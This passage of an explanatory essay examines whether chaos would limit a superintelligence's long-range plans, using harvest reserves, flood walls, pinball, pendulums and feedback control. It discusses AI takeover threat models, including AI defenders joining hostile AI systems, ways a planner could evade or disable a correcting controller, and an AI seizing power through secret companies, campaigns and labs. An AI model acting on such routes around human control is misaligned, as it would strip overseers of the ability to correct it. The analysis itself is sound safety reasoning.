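Their reply works better in some fields than in others. In it, people make the final decisions, which takes time. If a person needs a day to approve each correction, an error that doubles every two days grows 1.4-fold in the meantime, which hardly matters. If the error doubles every hour, as damage might during an automated attack on a computer network, it grows 17 million-fold. People could let their tools act without approval, but then they would have to trust the tools. The commenter who criticised the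 Swedish data doubts that this would be safe, because AI systems defending people against other AI systems might join those systems instead.

### What else helps a plan survive

A planner who cannot forecast particular events can still prepare for them with reserves. Suppose a town's harvest equals its needs on average but varies independently each year, typically by 15 per cent. Nobody can forecast the next ten harvests, but their total will typically differ from the town's needs by about 47 per cent of one year's supply (15 × √10). A town that starts with a full year's grain in store therefore has only a 2 or 3 per cent chance of running out in that time.

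A planner who keeps options open needs to know less about the future. Suppose a high flood wall costs a city 180 million, while a low wall on foundations strong enough for a higher one costs 120 million, and raising it later costs 70 million. The low wall is cheaper on average unless the chance of needing the high one is more than about 86 per cent (60/70). The city can therefore make a good decision with only a vague idea of future floods, as long as it notices in time that it has to build higher.

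It also helps to choose goals that the planner can reach by many routes. If ten independent routes each have a 30 per cent chance of success, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will work. Having ten routes helps much less if the same event could block them all. If a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each has a 90 per cent chance, the plan works only 12 per cent of the time. If the planner can detect a failed step and retry it once, the plan's chance of success rises to 82 per cent.

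The critic who described the robot hand applies this to hurricanes. A government that wants less storm damage might try to weaken storms as they form or steer them later. If neither works, it can change tax and insurance rules decades ahead to stop subsidising houses on exposed coasts, a policy that works without a forecast of any storm. For someone who only wants a high score at pinball, the critic suggests hiring an expert, moving the ball with a magnet or reprogramming the machine.

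Engineers can also build predictable machines by designing them to shrink errors at each step, where a chaotic system would amplify them. If a computer chip receives a 1 as a slightly weak voltage, it passes on a nearly perfect 1, so small errors don't build up over billions of steps. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives another example, a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), which swings chaotically but stands upright if its support vibrates fast enough. A single pendulum with its weight on a 20 cm rod stays upright if the support moves up and down by 1 cm either way at least 32 times a second. The vibration changes how errors behave, so nobody has to measure the pendulum.

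Finally, a planner can avoid the chaotic parts of a system. Professional pinball players usually catch the ball on a flipper, then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back to the flippers, a strategy Heninger describes in the conclusion to his calculation. The ball spends little time among the disks, and each return to the flipper gives the player a new starting position to measure. One critic claims that professionals can go for days without losing a ball. Even if that is exaggerated, the 12-bounce limit on prediction is a poor guide to how long they can play.

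### Steering, and steering back

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* uses such examples to argue that anyone who thinks chaos would stop a superintelligence must show that the superintelligence could not avoid or alter the chaotic systems in its way. That person's argument must also not rule out the large further progress that most people expect humans to make.

This is a fair answer to anyone who treats chaos as a guarantee of safety, but it does not show that the essay's conclusion is right, that chaos would not prevent a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity and taking over. The lack of proof that chaos sets a low limit on a superintelligence's abilities is not evidence that the limit is high. Whether a planner can get around chaos also depends on the goal. A planner can help a city survive storms by building walls, but the only way to put a storm over that city on a particular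 day next year is to control the atmosphere.

Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay discussed whether chaos might be an advantage. One called chaotic systems steerable, because someone who knows the dynamics and the present state can direct them with "arbitrarily weak influence". Another replied that anyone who knew that much could also predict the system, and that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it. According to a further comment, perfect knowledge is unnecessary, because some finite precision is enough for anyone who can keep pushing the system.

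Miyoshi and Sun's experiment with Lorenz's equations supports the comment about finite precision. Their program forecast the state only four trips around a spiral in advance, yet it usually kept the state in one spiral for more than 100 trips. Control can therefore last far longer than any forecast, as long as each forecast reaches far enough ahead for the program to choose the next push.

In a system with noise, the operator's influence cannot be arbitrarily weak. If random disturbances between measurements can be as large as D, and the operator's largest push is smaller than D, an unlucky run of disturbances will eventually carry the system too far from the chosen state for the operator to bring it back, even with perfect measurements.

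Another commenter pointed out that a controller with a faster feedback loop can cancel the small pushes of a much more intelligent planner. Suppose the planner gives a system a tiny push whose effect doubles every two days, while someone else measures the same system every day and corrects it. The effect grows unnoticed until it is about as large as the measurement error, and the next correction removes it. The person making the corrections need not know that anyone pushed, just as a thermostat makes up for an open window no matter who opened it.

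This is a strong objection to plans that rely on one subtle nudge, but it applies only to things that someone monitors and can correct. A planner can still push on something that nobody monitors, push harder than the controller can, or disable the controller. The commenter also suggested adding something to the system that repairs itself and keeps working towards the goal, and compared it to a glider, a pattern that travels across the grid in the Game of Life without losing its shape. An employee or a computer program could do this, giving the plan feedback again by measuring and correcting while the planner is absent.

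### Sorting plans

Chaos affects plans differently depending on how often the planner can observe the result and whether anyone has tried something similar before.

| Kind of plan | Example | Effect of chaos |
|---|---|---|
| A long chain of precise effects that nobody monitors | Delaying a train today so that two strangers meet in ten years | Rules it out |
| A plan that must work the first time, in conditions nobody has tried | The first flight of a new rocket | Makes it harder, though a wrong model is often the greater danger |
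| A plan with frequent observation and correction | Ending smallpox | Does not rule it out |

Greater intelligence would not let a planner carry out the plan with the train. If errors in the relevant events double every two days, they double about 1,800 times in ten years, and the planner would need to know the starting state to about 550 decimal places. This limit applies only when the chain of events passes through a chaotic system and must end in one exact result. A sealed clock can ring an alarm in ten years unattended, because its errors grow slowly.

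A plan that must work the first time may use plenty of feedback along the way, but the planner cannot learn from a failed attempt and try again. If the plan depends on 30 untested assumptions all being right, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the plan has a 21 per cent chance of success. If better theory and tests of the separate parts raise each chance to 99.5 per cent, the plan's chance rises to 86 per cent. Extra intelligence could help a lot with this, though it cannot supply data about conditions that nobody has observed.

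The lack of practice also makes such plans hard for an AI to learn. Barak and Edelman point out that in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the useful signal can shrink exponentially with the length of the task. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 23,000 gets through 1,000 steps. A program running a real company also cannot return to an earlier point and try a different decision, as a chess program can.

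An AI's attempt to seize power would probably combine the two feasible kinds of plan. Barak and Edelman say it might need to, for example, set up companies to raise money, win political campaigns in several countries and build laboratories without being noticed. Chaos does not rule these out, because the AI could observe the results of each and adjust. But secrecy might limit how often it could test its methods, and any final move that provoked open resistance might have to work the first time. People trying to contain the AI would face the same difficulty if their safeguards had to work on the first encounter with such a system.

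People can carry out long-range plans without long-range forecasts when they can rehearse the steps or correct course along the way. Central banks cannot forecast the economy several years ahead, so they review interest rates every few weeks. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in 1996 because its guidance software came from an older rocket and could not handle the faster flight. Apollo 11 landed people on the Moon at the first attempt in 1969. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 had rehearsed almost everything except the last 15 km of the descent. During that part of Apollo 11's descent, Neil Armstrong saw that the computer was taking the craft towards a field of boulders and steered past it by hand.
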